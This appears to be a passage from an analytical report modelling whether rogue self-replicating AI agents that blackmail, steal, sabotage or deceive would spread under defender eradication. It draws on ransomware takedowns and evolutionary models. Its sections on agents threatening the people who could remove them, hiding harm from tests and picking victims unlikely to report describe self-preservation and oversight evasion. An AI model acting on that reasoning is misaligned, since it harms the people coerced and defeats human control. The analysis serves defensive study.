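A copy running on a stranger's server would have to obtain all of this for itself. It would need to find out who was about to remove it, and then find something that this person feared enough to give in. The person would need the authority to stop the removal, and the threat would still fail if someone else removed the copy. Suppose the agent identifies the right person half the time, finds something to threaten them with in 20 per cent of those cases, persuades them in 30 per cent of the cases where it has a threat, and avoids removal by anyone else in 30 per cent of the cases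 where it persuades them. Its threats would prevent 0.9 per cent of removals. In the opening example, threats had to prevent 60 per cent to reduce the removal rate from a half to a fifth.

These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate why ability could matter more than willingness. If a more capable agent had twice the chance of success at every step, it would prevent 14 per cent of removals. If it made threats in only one confrontation out of ten, it would prevent 1.4 per cent, which is still more than the less capable agent would prevent by making threats every time. Selection might then favour more capable agents over more willing ones, and willingness to harm would spread only if the capable agents also had it.

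A little evidence suggests that attempts to influence others fail more often than they succeed. In the Grok town, agents made about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes. Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two completed vote trades across all five towns, and no completed bribes. These were offers to other agents, and people might respond differently to threats. But when an agent in AISI's live-internet incident invented several people to pressure a software maintainer, he refused.

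What an agent gains by harm depends as much on its access as on its skill. An AI office assistant can read its employer's email because the employer lets it. A model that escapes to someone else's computer may lose that access and most of its chances to learn secrets about the people who could remove it. An agent that stayed inside an organisation would have more power over those people but would also be easier for them to find.

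Agents can also survive by moving, which reduces what they gain from coercion. A lineage with 1,000 copies that loses one has lost 0.1 per cent of its members. At the speed of Palisade's tests, it can replace that copy within an hour if it has another computer available. If moving raises the survival rate to 70 per cent, threats can help only in the remaining 30 per cent of cases. The capable agent's advantage would fall from 14 per cent to about 6, and the less capable agent's from 0.9 to 0.4.

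Threats would therefore be most useful to an agent that could not move elsewhere, such as one with a single copy and no way to obtain another computer. Such an agent would have few descendants even if it succeeded. The main exception is a threat against someone who can remove many copies at once, such as the head of an international police operation. A successful threat would then save a large part of a lineage, but such people have colleagues who can take over, and they often have protection themselves.

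### Physical injury

Software can injure someone only through a machine it controls or a person who acts for it, so this kind of harm requires even more access than blackmail. It would also usually achieve less. A technician injured before deleting an agent can't call off the removal, as a frightened one might, and their employer can give the job to somebody else.

In the laboratory scenario with the trapped executive, his death would have stopped the decommissioning because the researchers made him the person responsible for it. A rogue replicator would face hosting companies, software firms and police in many countries, and no one person's death would end their efforts. Injuring people could help it coerce others by making its later threats more believable. Killing so many people that nobody could respond would end the opposition, but would require far greater capabilities.

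### Plausible advantages

None of these studies measured how much faster harmful agents grow than harmless ones, so every range in the table is a judgement based on the calculations above. The ranges show the advantage per round over agents that use the harmless alternative, before subtracting any losses from being caught.

| Kind of harm | Harmless alternative | Plausible advantage per round | Basis |
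|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised use of computers | Earning money and renting | 0 to 100%, but close to 0 if nearly all rogue agents do it | Judgement, using reported rental prices |
| Theft and fraud | Lawful work or gifts | 0 to 50% | Judgement; Akkil and colleagues recorded thefts but did not compare them with lawful income |
| Sabotage of rival agents | Using a free computer, or cooperating | About 0 if computers are plentiful, up to 20% if they are scarce | Judgement; Anthropic observed sabotage but not its effect on survival or copying |
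| Coercion of people who could remove the agent | Moving, or keeping spare copies | 1 to 14%, and less than half as much if the agent can usually move | Judgement, from invented chances of success |
| Physical injury | Hiding or moving | About 0 | Judgement |

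## Estimating the cost of detection and eradication

Coercion works only if the victim knows about it. An agent that threatens a technician has to contact them, and the technician can then keep the message, report it and ask for help. An agent that quietly uses a neglected server gives nobody a reason to look for it. Harm therefore carries a risk of detection and eradication that harmless agents avoid, and if that risk is large enough, agents willing to harm will leave fewer copies than the rest.

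Threats can easily provoke enough removals to cancel the ones they prevent. Suppose there are 1,000 copies of the more capable agent from the earlier example, whose threats prevented 14 per cent of removals. Without threats, 500 would survive a round. The agents can't tell which removal attempts will succeed, so they threaten everyone they can, and with the earlier probabilities 400 of them send a threat. This saves 72 agents, so 572 survive. But 272 of the survivors have threatened someone who may go to the police. If defenders trace and remove a quarter of these 272, 504 agents are left, and their advantage over compliant agents shrinks from 14 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

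The table repeats the calculation for other tracing rates, and for the less capable agent, whose threats prevented 0.9 per cent of removals.

| Share of surviving senders that defenders trace and remove | Advantage, more capable agent | Advantage, less capable agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | +14% | +0.9% |
| 10% | +9% | −0.2% |
| 25% | +1% | −2% |
| 50% | −13% | −5% |

The tracing rates, like the rest of the example, are invented. The true rate would depend heavily on whether victims report threats, and people facing blackmail have a reason not to.

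Other kinds of harm expose an agent less. If the median time to detect an intruder is ten days and the chance of discovery is the same every day, owners will find about 38 per cent of hijackers within a week. An agent that rents its computer avoids this loss, but if nearly all replicators hijack computers, they all bear it and their shares of the population don't change. Victims of fraud usually notice the missing money, though they may not know that an AI agent took it. Sabotaging another rogue agent probably carries the least risk from people, because the victim can't report it to anyone.

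### Targeted and indiscriminate eradication

Suppose 100 of 1,000 replicators are harm-willing, and defenders can remove 500 agents in a round. If they follow up threats first, which is called targeted eradication, they might remove 90 harm-willing agents and 410 others, and the harm-willing share of the population would fall from 10 per cent to 2. If they remove agents in the order they find them, the same amount of work would remove about 50 harm-willing agents and 450 others, and the share would stay at about 10 per cent.

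The second approach is indiscriminate eradication. A hosting company does this if it wipes every suspicious machine, and so does a government that cuts off part of the internet after an attack. An alarming enough attack might lead defenders to remove 90 per cent of all replicators, including those that had never harmed anyone. Because this would reduce every variant by the same proportion, the variant that provoked it would lose nothing relative to the others. If its threats had already given it a 14 per cent advantage, it would keep that advantage. Harm-willing agents could therefore make up a growing share of a shrinking population, and could even provoke defenders into wiping out the whole population.

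Sweeps also make the outcome depend more on chance. If only ten agents survive from a population in which 10 per cent were harm-willing, there is about a 35 per cent chance that no survivor is harm-willing. A sweep can be more targeted than it looks if agents tend to install their copies on nearby machines. A company that wipes the whole network from which a threat came will then also remove many of the sender's relatives.

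To target harmful variants, defenders have to know which agents did what. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played a committee of senior American officials advising the President on a global cyberattack. They learned only in the second turn, set about a week later, that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. RAND lists proper attribution as a key need in shaping the international response. Targeted eradication requires even finer attribution, because defenders have to distinguish one variant of agent from another.

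### Concealment instead of restraint

Defenders can target only the harm they detect. This favours conditional harm, which an agent does only when it expects the harm to benefit it or to go undetected.

Suppose 50 agents in a population of 1,000 do harm openly, 50 do harm only under certain conditions, and 900 are compliant. In each round, defenders remove 60 per cent of the open agents and 50 per cent of the compliant ones, but only 40 per cent of the conditional ones, which profit from harm and seldom reveal themselves. The survivors then double in number. After ten rounds, the open group has shrunk to about 5, the conditional group has grown to about 310, and the compliant group is still at 900. The harm-willing share has risen from 10 to 26 per cent, even though defenders removed openly harmful agents at the highest rate.

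Even very simple programs can evolve to hide what they do. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a case from Charles Ofria's research on digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. Ofria was studying how they cope with high mutation rates. His organisms could copy themselves faster by performing certain tasks, and he wanted to rule out improvements of that kind. Whenever an organism mutated, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent.

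Copying rates stayed level at first, then began to rise. Ofria eventually found that his test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying in response to those inputs. They passed the test because they appeared not to copy at all, then copied faster than their ancestors outside it.

He next used the same random inputs in the test as in the normal environment. This helped, but the rates kept rising, because organisms evolved that performed the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage in the normal environment and removing, in real time, any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

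Ofria's organisms evolved to hide fast copying from his tests without planning to. AI agents have a head start, since some models can already recognise that they are probably in a test. Occasional harm is also hard to catch in a small number of tests. But Ofria tested every mutant in the same way, which is a much steadier pressure than police and hosting companies could apply. Fast copying is also always an advantage, whereas hiding a willingness to harm helps an agent only if the harm itself brings some benefit.

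A reader of Boudry's essay compared trained AI to a child who learns not to take cookies from a jar, then takes them again once it can do so unnoticed. Boudry replied that the comparison works only because the child already wants cookies. His reply is a reasonable objection to assuming that every obedient model has hidden desires. It is weaker for a mixed population, where some variants may already do harm when they can do so unnoticed, and removing the careless variants leaves these more room to spread.

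Coercion is harder to hide than theft, because the victim always knows about it. Imperfect detection would therefore tend to shift harm away from threats and towards theft, fraud and unnoticed sabotage. An agent could still make threats if it picked victims who seemed likely to stay silent.

### Loud and quiet malicious software

Criminal malware provides the closest available evidence of how defenders respond to harmful programs. Criminals use ransomware to encrypt a victim's files and demand payment for unlocking them, so the victim has to learn of the attack. Other malware steals passwords or uses the computer's processor, and works best when nobody notices it.

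Ransomware attacks have increased even though ransomware announces itself to its victims, which suggests that announcing oneself does not usually lead to eradication. Techzine's *2025 was a new record year for ransomware* reports that the security firm NCC Group counted 7,874 attacks in 2025, 50 per cent more than the year before. The monthly average was 656, and SecurityInfoWatch's *NCC Group Report Shows Persistent High Ransomware Activity* (2026) gives 749 for May 2026.

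Quiet programs can last because nobody gets around to removing them. Routers still carried VPNFilter, a program that hides on them, two years after it became known, according to a Trend Micro report cited in *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), a study of a police operation against services that sell attacks on websites. But defenders pursue quiet programs too. In 2025, Microsoft and Europol took over more than 2,300 internet domains to dismantle the network behind Lumma Stealer, which steals passwords and other data.

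No study seems to have measured whether programs that reveal themselves last longer than programs that stay hidden. The growth of ransomware doesn't answer this, because attack counts measure how active criminals are rather than how long each copy of their software survives. By the time a victim reads the ransom demand, that copy has done its damage, so the criminals lose little if someone deletes it. A rogue replicator that threatens a victim to avoid deletion is in a much worse position, because the same copy has to keep running after the victim knows about it.

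### DarkSide and its successors

The DarkSide group rented its ransomware to other criminals, known as affiliates, for a share of the ransoms. In May 2021, the software shut down Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the fuel on the east coast of the United States. The outage lasted six days and caused shortages. Fortune (2021) reported that DarkSide hinted that it was sorry and suggested that a partner might be to blame, while its website kept listing new victims.

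Krebs on Security (2021) reports that a week after the attack, DarkSide said it was closing because someone had seized its servers and drained its funds. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Seizes $2.3 Million in Cryptocurrency* explains how investigators followed Colonial's payment through Bitcoin's public ledger. They recovered 63.7 of about 75 bitcoins, or 85 per cent. The closure may have been partly for show. Quartz reports speculation that DarkSide used the police as an excuse not to pay its affiliates.

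The attack also hurt other criminals. ITPro's *Ransomware operators in turmoil after Colonial Pipeline backlash* describes a popular crime forum cutting ties with ransomware groups in general, and the security firm ReliaQuest says that the attack drew police attention to many of them. Anderson, in *DarkSide Ransomware Operation Shuts Down and RaaS Operators Place Limits on Attacks*, reports that other operators responded by restricting whom their affiliates could attack. The pressure changed their choice of victims, but they continued to extort people.

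In July, a group called BlackMatter appeared. CrowdStrike's *CARBON SPIDER Embraces Big Game Hunting, Part 2* attributes it to DarkSide's operators because the two groups' software had so much in common. Peter Mackenzie of the security firm Sophos told SiliconANGLE (2021) that BlackMatter's software even had the same weaknesses, which another company had been secretly using to unlock victims' files. Changing the name did not protect the group from defenders who knew the code. If rogue agents inherited their parents' flaws in the same way, a defender who found a flaw in one copy could use it against the whole lineage.

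BlackMatter announced in November 2021 that it was closing. BleepingComputer links it to a third group, BlackCat (also called ALPHV), which was either another rebrand or the work of former affiliates. After police acted against BlackCat in December 2023, its administrator encouraged affiliates to attack hospitals. According to an FBI advisory, the group then leaked data from nearly 70 victims, and healthcare was the most common sector among them, probably because of the administrator's message. The attempt to eradicate the group left it able to operate and seems to have made it more harmful.

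### LockBit after the police operation

LockBit, a larger ransomware group, faced a more thorough operation. SC Media's *Operation Cronos dismantled LockBit ransomware group by undermining affiliate trust* (2026) reports that the group had over 2,500 victims and took more than $500 million in ransoms between 2020 and 2024. In February 2024, the FBI, Britain's National Crime Agency and their partners seized LockBit's website, control panels and source code. They used the website to expose nearly 200 affiliates and to show that LockBit had broken its promises to keep affiliates anonymous and to delete stolen data. Trend Micro adds that bans from two leading crime forums made it hard for the group's leader to publish a reply.

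LockBit has been trying to come back ever since. It announced a new version in December 2024, but Arete, a firm that investigates ransomware attacks, saw no incidents involving that version in 2025. Check Point identified a dozen victims in September 2025, half of them hit by a still newer version, LockBit 5.0. In December, the group listed over 110 victims, but LeMagIT's *Ransomware : comment LockBit met en scène son retour* found that only 48 of the claims were new, and that some of those attacks were months old. By February 2026, criminals were using LockBit 5.0 in active campaigns, and Help Net Security's *LockBit 5.0 ransomware expands its reach across Windows, Linux, and ESXi* (2026) reports that its makers had put more effort into concealment.

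The police clearly reduced LockBit's share of ransomware attacks, as it dropped out of the ten most active groups in 2025. But total attacks rose by half that year, and Qilin, the new leader, carried out 13 per cent of them. The police operation targeted one organisation, and its competitors were just as willing to extort people. Removing the most notorious lineage of rogue agents could likewise leave the share of agents willing to harm almost unchanged, if other harm-willing lineages moved onto the computers it had vacated.

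### Limits of the comparison with ransomware

People write the new versions of this software, as they do with computer viruses. They also choose the victims and stop using a name when it attracts too much attention. After a takedown, the same people can use their skills to start again, so deleting the programs does little to prevent new ones. Deleting every copy of a rogue AI lineage would do more, unless its instructions and notes had spread to other lineages, because no programmer would be waiting to rebuild it.

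People can also change their behaviour before anyone removes them. The groups that restricted their affiliates after the Colonial attack did so because they expected trouble. This was not selection, because the restraint did not come from the loss of less careful groups. Rogue agents that read about deletions might also adjust, and a population could then become more restrained, or more secretive, much faster than the calculations of survival and copying imply.

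### What makes a replicator conspicuous

Harmless replicators also leave signs that defenders could look for. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual activity on graphics processors, newly installed programs for running models, and network scanning. Defenders may still miss these signs because AI companies routinely move large models between servers and the replicas in the tests varied in their setup.

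Any replicator produces most of these signs, whether or not it is willing to harm people. If defenders removed every unexplained program that moved 119 gigabytes of weights, they would shrink the population without changing the share willing to do harm.

| Sign | Which replicators produce it | Effect of smaller models |
|---|---|---|
| Large file transfers | All | Weaker |
| Heavy use of scarce processors | All | Weaker, because more machines are suitable |
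| Payments for rented computers | Those that rent | Absent if hijacked devices are enough |
| Extortion payments | Those that extort money | None |
| Reports from victims | Those that harm someone who notices | None |

The signs that all replicators share are weaker in those that run smaller models. Air and colleagues' largest open-weight model takes up about one byte per parameter. At that rate, a 27-billion-parameter model would occupy about 27 gigabytes, less than many video games. A home connection uploading 20 megabits a second would need about three hours to send it, compared with thirteen for the larger model. Air and colleagues also note that models of this size fit on high-end consumer graphics cards, so defenders could no longer concentrate on the few places with data-centre processors.

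In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm (a program that spreads from machine to machine) that runs open-weight models on the computers it takes over. In their laboratory network, it spread across Linux and Windows machines and internet-connected devices. Because it doesn't use a commercial AI service or rented computers, no AI provider can cut it off and there are no payments to trace. Guan and colleagues put the attacker's added cost per infection at zero. That figure leaves out the risk that a machine's owner notices the worm, which matters most for selection.

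The shift to small models probably makes coercion less advantageous. An agent on a server whose owner would find it within ten days loses at most ten days by revealing itself, whereas one that could have stayed on a household device for a year might lose most of the year. The agent on the household device also has less reason to threaten anyone, because few people are trying to remove it. But a lineage with many copies that each need little compute can more easily survive losing the ones that make threats. Smaller models could therefore lead to a larger population that is harder to eradicate, but with a smaller share of agents that openly coerce people.

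### Responses that favour restraint

Defenders can make harm riskier for agents by tracing more of those responsible, but they need victims to come forward. The Department of Justice thanked Colonial for quickly telling the authorities about the attack. Blackmail victims might be more willing to come forward if they could report a threat without exposing the secret behind it.

Defenders can also remove an agent's relatives. In the first example, tracing 10 per cent of the surviving senders would leave the more capable agents with a 9 per cent advantage. If defenders also removed two close relatives of each sender they traced, that would become a disadvantage of about 2 per cent. This works only if the relatives share the inherited trait that made the sender dangerous. If that trait is an instruction, removing every agent with the same weights would also remove many compliant ones, making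 the response closer to indiscriminate.

Defenders can also reduce what an agent gains by harming people. An organisation can require several people to approve any decision to call off a removal, so that threatening one of them achieves little. Police can publicise extortionists' broken promises, as they did with LockBit. This might work even better against rogue agents, because a copy that promises to keep a secret can't guarantee that the other copies will.

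Ofria's experience suggests detecting conditional harm by watching what agents do in their normal surroundings instead of relying on tests they might recognise. This is much harder with a rogue population than with organisms on a researcher's own computer, because defenders would see only some of the agents and would often have to work out their ancestry from files the agents left behind.

Finally, restraint has to improve an agent's chances of survival. If defenders delete harmless replicators as quickly as harmful ones, an agent gains nothing by leaving people alone, and one that faces certain deletion has nothing to lose by making threats. Sparing harmless replicators would let them multiply, and some of their descendants could later become harmful. Defenders can avoid this by removing harmful agents first and the rest afterwards, so that restrained agents still survive longer.

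## Calculating how the harm-willing share changes

Whether the harm-willing share of a population rises or falls depends on the balance between the gains that harm brings an agent and the removals it provokes. The calculation is simple enough to repeat with other figures. All the inputs below are illustrative, including those from published models, because nobody has observed a rogue population.

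### Repeated shutdown attempts

Suppose 100,000 agents are running and 1 per cent of them are harm-willing. Defenders try three times to shut them all down, and the agents make no copies between attempts. Each attempt leaves 50 per cent of the harm-willing agents running, but only 5 per cent of the compliant ones.

| Attempts so far | Harm-willing agents | Compliant agents | Odds | Harm-willing share |
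|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 500 | 4,950 | 10 to 99 | 9% |
| 2 | 250 | 248 | 100 to 99 | 50% |
| 3 | 125 | 12 | 1,000 to 99 | 91% |

The odds are the number of harm-willing agents for every compliant one. Harm-willing agents survive ten times as often, so each attempt multiplies the odds by ten:

odds after an attempt = odds before it × (harm-willing survival rate ÷ compliant survival rate)

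Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the share. The whole calculation applies Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in light of new evidence. Here the evidence is that an agent is still running. An agent still running after two attempts is about 50 per cent likely to be harm-willing, although no agent has changed.

Filtering alone makes harm-willing agents common among the survivors, but it reduces their number from 1,000 to 125. They can do more harm in total only if they also make copies. If both kinds of agent copy themselves equally fast, copying restores their numbers without changing the odds that an agent is harm-willing. If one kind copies faster, the odds must also be multiplied by the ratio of the two kinds' growth factors.

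A tenfold difference in survival is extreme, and a smaller one changes the harm-willing share more slowly. For that share to grow from 1 per cent to half of the population, its odds have to grow 99-fold. This takes ln 99 ÷ ln(survival ratio) attempts, where ln is the natural logarithm. That is two attempts at a ratio of 10, ten at the opening example's ratio of 1.6, and 35 at 1.14, the ratio for the more capable blackmailers before defenders trace any of them.

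The table also assumes that every attempt works as well as the one before. Suppose instead that 5 per cent of both kinds of agent are on machines that nobody checks. The first attempt could produce the same result, but all 4,950 surviving compliant agents would be on those machines. The second attempt would therefore remove only harm-willing agents, and their share would fall from 9 to about 5 per cent.

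### Continuous growth

In practice, agents would make copies and defenders would remove them at irregular times instead of in rounds. If a variant grows at a steady net rate *r*, its numbers after time *t* are its starting numbers multiplied by exp(*r* × *t*), where exp means the number *e* (about 2.72) raised to that power. Dividing the harm-willing numbers by the compliant numbers gives

odds(*t*) = odds(0) × exp(Δ*r* × *t*)

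where Δ*r* is the harm-willing variant's net growth rate minus the compliant variant's.

A harm-willing share of 1 per cent grows to 50 per cent in a time of ln 99 ÷ Δ*r*, or about 4.6 ÷ Δ*r*. If Δ*r* is 0.1 a week, this takes 46 weeks. The share would be 9 per cent after 23 weeks and 91 per cent after 69, so an observer who checked during the first few months might see little reason for concern.

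Only the difference between the growth rates matters. The change in share takes 46 weeks whether the two variants grow at 0.6 and 0.5 a week or shrink at 0.2 and 0.3. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) makes the same point about a standard model from biology. In that model, limited resources can change the size of a population, but the shares depend only on how fast each type reproduces and what its offspring inherit.

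Growth rates would also vary over time, and a simple average can then give the wrong answer. Suppose the odds rise by 20 per cent in nine weeks out of ten, but in the tenth week the police learn to recognise the harm-willing variant and cut the odds by 90 per cent. The average weekly multiplier is 1.09, which suggests growth, but the odds nearly halve over the ten weeks, because 1.2⁹ × 0.1 is about 0.52. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, show that the average logarithm of growth determines which type prevails in the long run. They also point out that AI systems with the same weights can all fail together, which makes such occasional disasters plausible.

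### The break-even point

Δ*r* is the difference between the growth rates of the two variants. Harm adds *g* to the harm-willing variant's rate by producing extra copies and preventing removals. It subtracts *d* because defenders respond by removing more of that variant. It may also provoke sweeps that remove every kind of replicator at a rate *u*.

- Harm-willing growth rate = copying − ordinary removal + *g* − *d* − *u*
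- Compliant growth rate = copying − ordinary removal − *u*
- Δ*r* = *g* − *d*

The share therefore stays the same when *d* equals *g*. Indiscriminate eradication sweeps do not change the share because they cancel out in the subtraction.

The same result can be written per harmful act. If each agent commits *h* harmful acts a week, and an average act gains the variant *v* copies and costs it *p*, then

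Δ*r* = *h* × (*v* − *p*)

How often agents do harm affects the speed of the change but not its direction. Suppose an agent commits one harmful act every four weeks, and each act gains it 0.4 of a copy on average and carries a 10 per cent chance of being traced. Then Δ*r* is 0.25 × (0.4 − 0.1), or 0.075, and the variant needs 61 weeks to go from 1 per cent to half. If defenders also remove two of the agent's relatives whenever they trace it, the expected loss per act, *p*, rises to 0.3 copies and the variant needs 184 weeks. The share falls if *p* is greater than the gain of 0.4.

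Among the more capable agents in the earlier blackmail example, threats saved 72, and 272 that had made threats survived. If defenders traced 72 of those 272, or 26 per cent, the losses would cancel the gain. For the less capable agents, tracing only about 8 per cent would cancel it.

Sweeps cancel out of the calculation only if harm gives no protection against them. The more capable agents' threats prevented 14 per cent of removals, which gave them a 14 per cent advantage when defenders would otherwise have removed half of all agents. If defenders would otherwise have removed 90 per cent, and threats still prevented 14 per cent of removals, survival would rise from 10 to 23 per cent, an advantage of 130 per cent. A harsher sweep can therefore give coercive agents a larger advantage, unless defenders run it so that threats cannot stop it.

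Lo and Zhao find that rewards can cancel out in a similar way. In their model, an AI system can spend some of its resources on helping people, and people can help AI systems recover from failures. If people help all systems equally, the helpful systems spend resources that the others keep, so selection works against them. If helping people reduces the number of copies a system makes by 5 per cent in each generation, the odds of finding a fully helpful system fall to about 8 per cent of their starting value after 50 generations (0.95⁵⁰).

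If helpful systems began with 99 per cent of the population, they would still have about 88 per cent. A compliant rogue agent might lose less than the model's helpful systems do, because it only has to refrain from harm, whereas they have to provide a service.

### New variants and imperfect inheritance

If harm costs an agent more than it gains, selection makes the disposition rarer but may never eliminate it. Changes to instructions or further training can keep turning some copies of compliant agents harm-willing. Let μ be the proportion of copies that change in this way in each round, and *s* the proportion by which harm-willing agents fall behind compliant ones (a cost here, not a survival rate). When the harm-willing share *x* is small, it loses about *s* × *x* in each round and gains about μ. The two are equal when

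*x* = μ ÷ *s*

With μ at 0.001 and *s* at 0.05, the share settles at about 2 per cent wherever it starts. From zero it would rise to that level, and from 30 per cent it would fall to about 5 per cent in 50 rounds and then level off near 2. If defenders raised *s* tenfold, to 0.5, the share would settle at 0.2 per cent. If μ were larger than *s*, perhaps because people kept altering agents to make them more aggressive, harm-willing agents would eventually dominate even though selection acted against them.

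Changes in the other direction can stop harm from spreading even when it pays. Harris uses the Price equation, which splits the change in a population's average trait into two parts:

change in the average = effect of selection + effect of imperfect inheritance

Suppose 10 per cent of agents are harm-willing and have a 14 per cent reproductive advantage. Selection alone would raise their share to 11.2 per cent in the next generation. If 15 per cent of their offspring failed to inherit the disposition, perhaps because their parents softened an instruction when rewriting it, the share would instead fall to 9.6 per cent.

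While the variant is rare, a 14 per cent advantage can offset the loss of the disposition in about 12 per cent of copies per generation, but a 1 per cent advantage can offset a loss in only about 1 per cent. A small benefit from harm can therefore spread the disposition only if nearly all copies inherit it.

In a related effect that biologists call "survival of the flattest", a type that reproduces quickly can lose to a slower one if most of its offspring lack what made it successful. Harris notes that experiments with viruses have confirmed this. Coercion that worked only with one exact combination of instructions, notes and access would have the same weakness. A simple habit of hiding might survive copying errors much better.

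### Chance loss of rare variants

These formulas describe averages, which are reliable for thousands of agents but not for a handful. In the opening example, a harm-willing agent had an 80 per cent chance of surviving each round, and every survivor made one copy. Suppose there is only one such agent, and let *q* be the chance that its lineage eventually dies out. Either defenders remove the agent in the first round, or it survives and both of the resulting lineages die out later:

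*q* = 0.2 + 0.8 × *q*²

The solution is 0.25, so one lineage in four dies out even with an advantage of 60 per cent. Lineages with smaller advantages are much more likely to die out. The table also gives the chance of extinction for the two kinds of blackmailer before defenders trace any of them.

| Harm-willing agent | Survival per round | Chance that one founder's lineage dies out | Chance that all lineages from ten founders die out |
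|---|---|---|---|
| Opening example | 80% | 25% | About one in a million |
| More capable blackmailer | 57% | 75% | 6% |
| Less capable blackmailer | 50.5% | 98% | 84% |

The last row agrees with a rough rule from population genetics that a single new variant's chance of lasting success is about twice its advantage, when that advantage is small. The less capable blackmailer has an advantage of 0.9 per cent and a 1.8 per cent chance of lasting success.

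A steady supply of new variants makes up for these losses. If 1,000 compliant agents produce one new harm-willing agent per round, and each new agent has a 75 per cent chance of founding a lasting lineage, one will probably succeed within a round or two. If the chance is 2 per cent, the first success would take about 50 rounds on average. Bad luck is therefore most likely to end the process when few agents escape and their copies rarely change.

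Harm-willing agents can also become more common by luck. If harm made no difference to survival or copying, a variant that made up 1 per cent of a population of fixed size would still have a 1 per cent chance of eventually making up all of it.

### Agents that choose when to do harm

An agent that does harm at every opportunity gets the average value of *v* − *p*. An agent with a conditional disposition can skip the opportunities where it would lose more than it would gain.

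Suppose half of all potential victims would report a threat, which would lose the variant 0.6 of a copy on average, and the other half would probably stay silent, which would lose it 0.1. Every threat also gains the variant 0.3 of a copy. An agent that threatens everyone loses 0.05 of a copy per opportunity. An agent that threatens only the victims likely to stay silent gains 0.1 per opportunity, although it makes half as many threats. It would still gain 0.05 if it misjudged one victim in five, and it would break even if it misjudged two in five. Conditional harm is therefore the most successful form of the disposition, as long as agents can tell the victims apart using few resources.

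Lo and Zhao calculate when punishment favours genuine compliance over pretence. In their model, people limit the copying of AI systems they judge to be self-directed, which means devoting all their resources to making copies. Compliant systems give up 10 per cent of their copies to help people. "Display" systems are self-directed but give up 15 per cent to look compliant, and "escape" systems give up 20 per cent to copy themselves where people have no control. People misclassify one in ten of the self-directed and compliant systems.

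| Cut in copying for systems judged self-directed | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0.910** | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | **0.873** | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | **0.850** | 0.800 |

The figures show how fast each type copies itself relative to a self-directed system that nobody punishes, with the fastest type in bold. Compliant systems copy fastest only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. With a harsher penalty, mistaken punishment slows compliant systems so much that systems that only pretend to comply copy faster.

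The upper limit depends heavily on the error rate. If people misjudged only one system in twenty, compliant systems would narrowly outgrow display systems even if people blocked all copying by systems they judged self-directed. The model describes systems whose copying people still mostly control, but defenders who mistakenly deleted compliant rogue agents could create the same incentive to pretend. The change would also be slow. At the 90 per cent penalty, display systems grow less than 4 per cent faster than compliant ones per generation. Starting from 1 per cent, they would need about 124 generations to catch up.

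### Agents that design their successors

All of this assumes that most copies resemble their parents and that selection then determines which ones spread. Agents might instead design successors very unlike themselves. Harris models this as a tree of possible programs. Each program has a certain chance of producing each of its possible successors, and the computing power people choose to give it determines its fitness.

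Fitness does not have to rise in this model, since a program could design a slightly worse successor, which designs a worse one in turn. A program's success depends on the long-run growth of its descendants, so a program with better descendants can still overtake one that does well now.

Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest level the programs can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and only copies itself, so these copies preserve whatever has worked so far, however badly the other successors turn out.

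In the theory, fitness is then the sum of a contribution from genuine capability and one from deceiving the people who hand out computing power. Under the same conditions, the population approaches the highest reachable level of both, because deception still adds to fitness when capability can go no higher.

How fast deceptive programs spread depends on how many copies deception adds relative to capability. If capability adds up to 3 copies per generation and deception up to 1, the best honest program makes 3 copies and an equally capable deceptive one makes 4. Deceptive programs would then grow from 1 per cent of the population to half in about 16 generations. If capability added up to 99 copies instead, deception would increase the number of copies by only about 1 per cent, and the same change would take about 460 generations.

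The result depends on strong assumptions. Capability and deception must contribute independently, and programs must pass them on separately, so that a deceptive program is neither better nor worse at designing capable successors. The result also assumes that lineages don't communicate, form coalitions, merge their code or adjust their designs to what people do, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did share techniques. Finally, it assumes that people provide the computers, while a rogue population would have to find its own.

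The theorem assumes that deception increases fitness, so applying it to coercion requires knowing whether coercion does too, after accounting for the removals it provokes. If it does, the same reasoning would predict as much coercion as the agents could reach, and if it reduces fitness, as little as possible. Self-design therefore doesn't determine whether harm spreads, although it could make agents much better at whichever strategy works.

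Self-design could also make the starting rate less important. Under selection alone, a behaviour takes longer to spread if it starts out rarer. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* shows that if agents can learn a useful behaviour and pass it on, the expected wait has an upper limit, even if no agent had the behaviour at first. Suppose agents start out making no threats but would do best by making them in 30 per cent of confrontations. If each generation closes a tenth of the remaining gap, they would make threats in about 20 per cent of confrontations after ten generations.

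Agents that generate several versions of themselves and keep the best one would reach the behaviour that selection favours faster, but they could be wrong about which version is best. In the same model, agents that make this mistake reach the wrong behaviour sooner if they compare more versions. Agents that overestimated what threats achieve could adopt them widely and lose copies as a result, while agents that overestimated how effective the police are could give up harm that would have helped them replicate. Selection could correct either mistake, but perhaps only slowly.

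### Which inputs matter most

In the table's first row, 1 per cent of agents are initially harm-willing, harm adds 0.15 a week to their growth rate, and targeted removals subtract 0.05 a week. Each later row changes only the inputs listed in it.

Raising the starting share from 0.1 per cent to 5 per cent makes harm-willing agents a majority 40 weeks sooner. If targeted removals triple, they never become a majority. The most important input is therefore the difference between how much agents gain from doing harm and how much they lose by it, and nobody has measured either for AI agents that copy themselves. Lo and Zhao say that the inputs to their model are also hard to estimate, and they present their results as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

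| Illustrative scenario | Δ*r* per week | Time to reach half | Share after a year | Evidence for the changed input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 | 46 weeks | 65% | None of the inputs comes from a rogue population |
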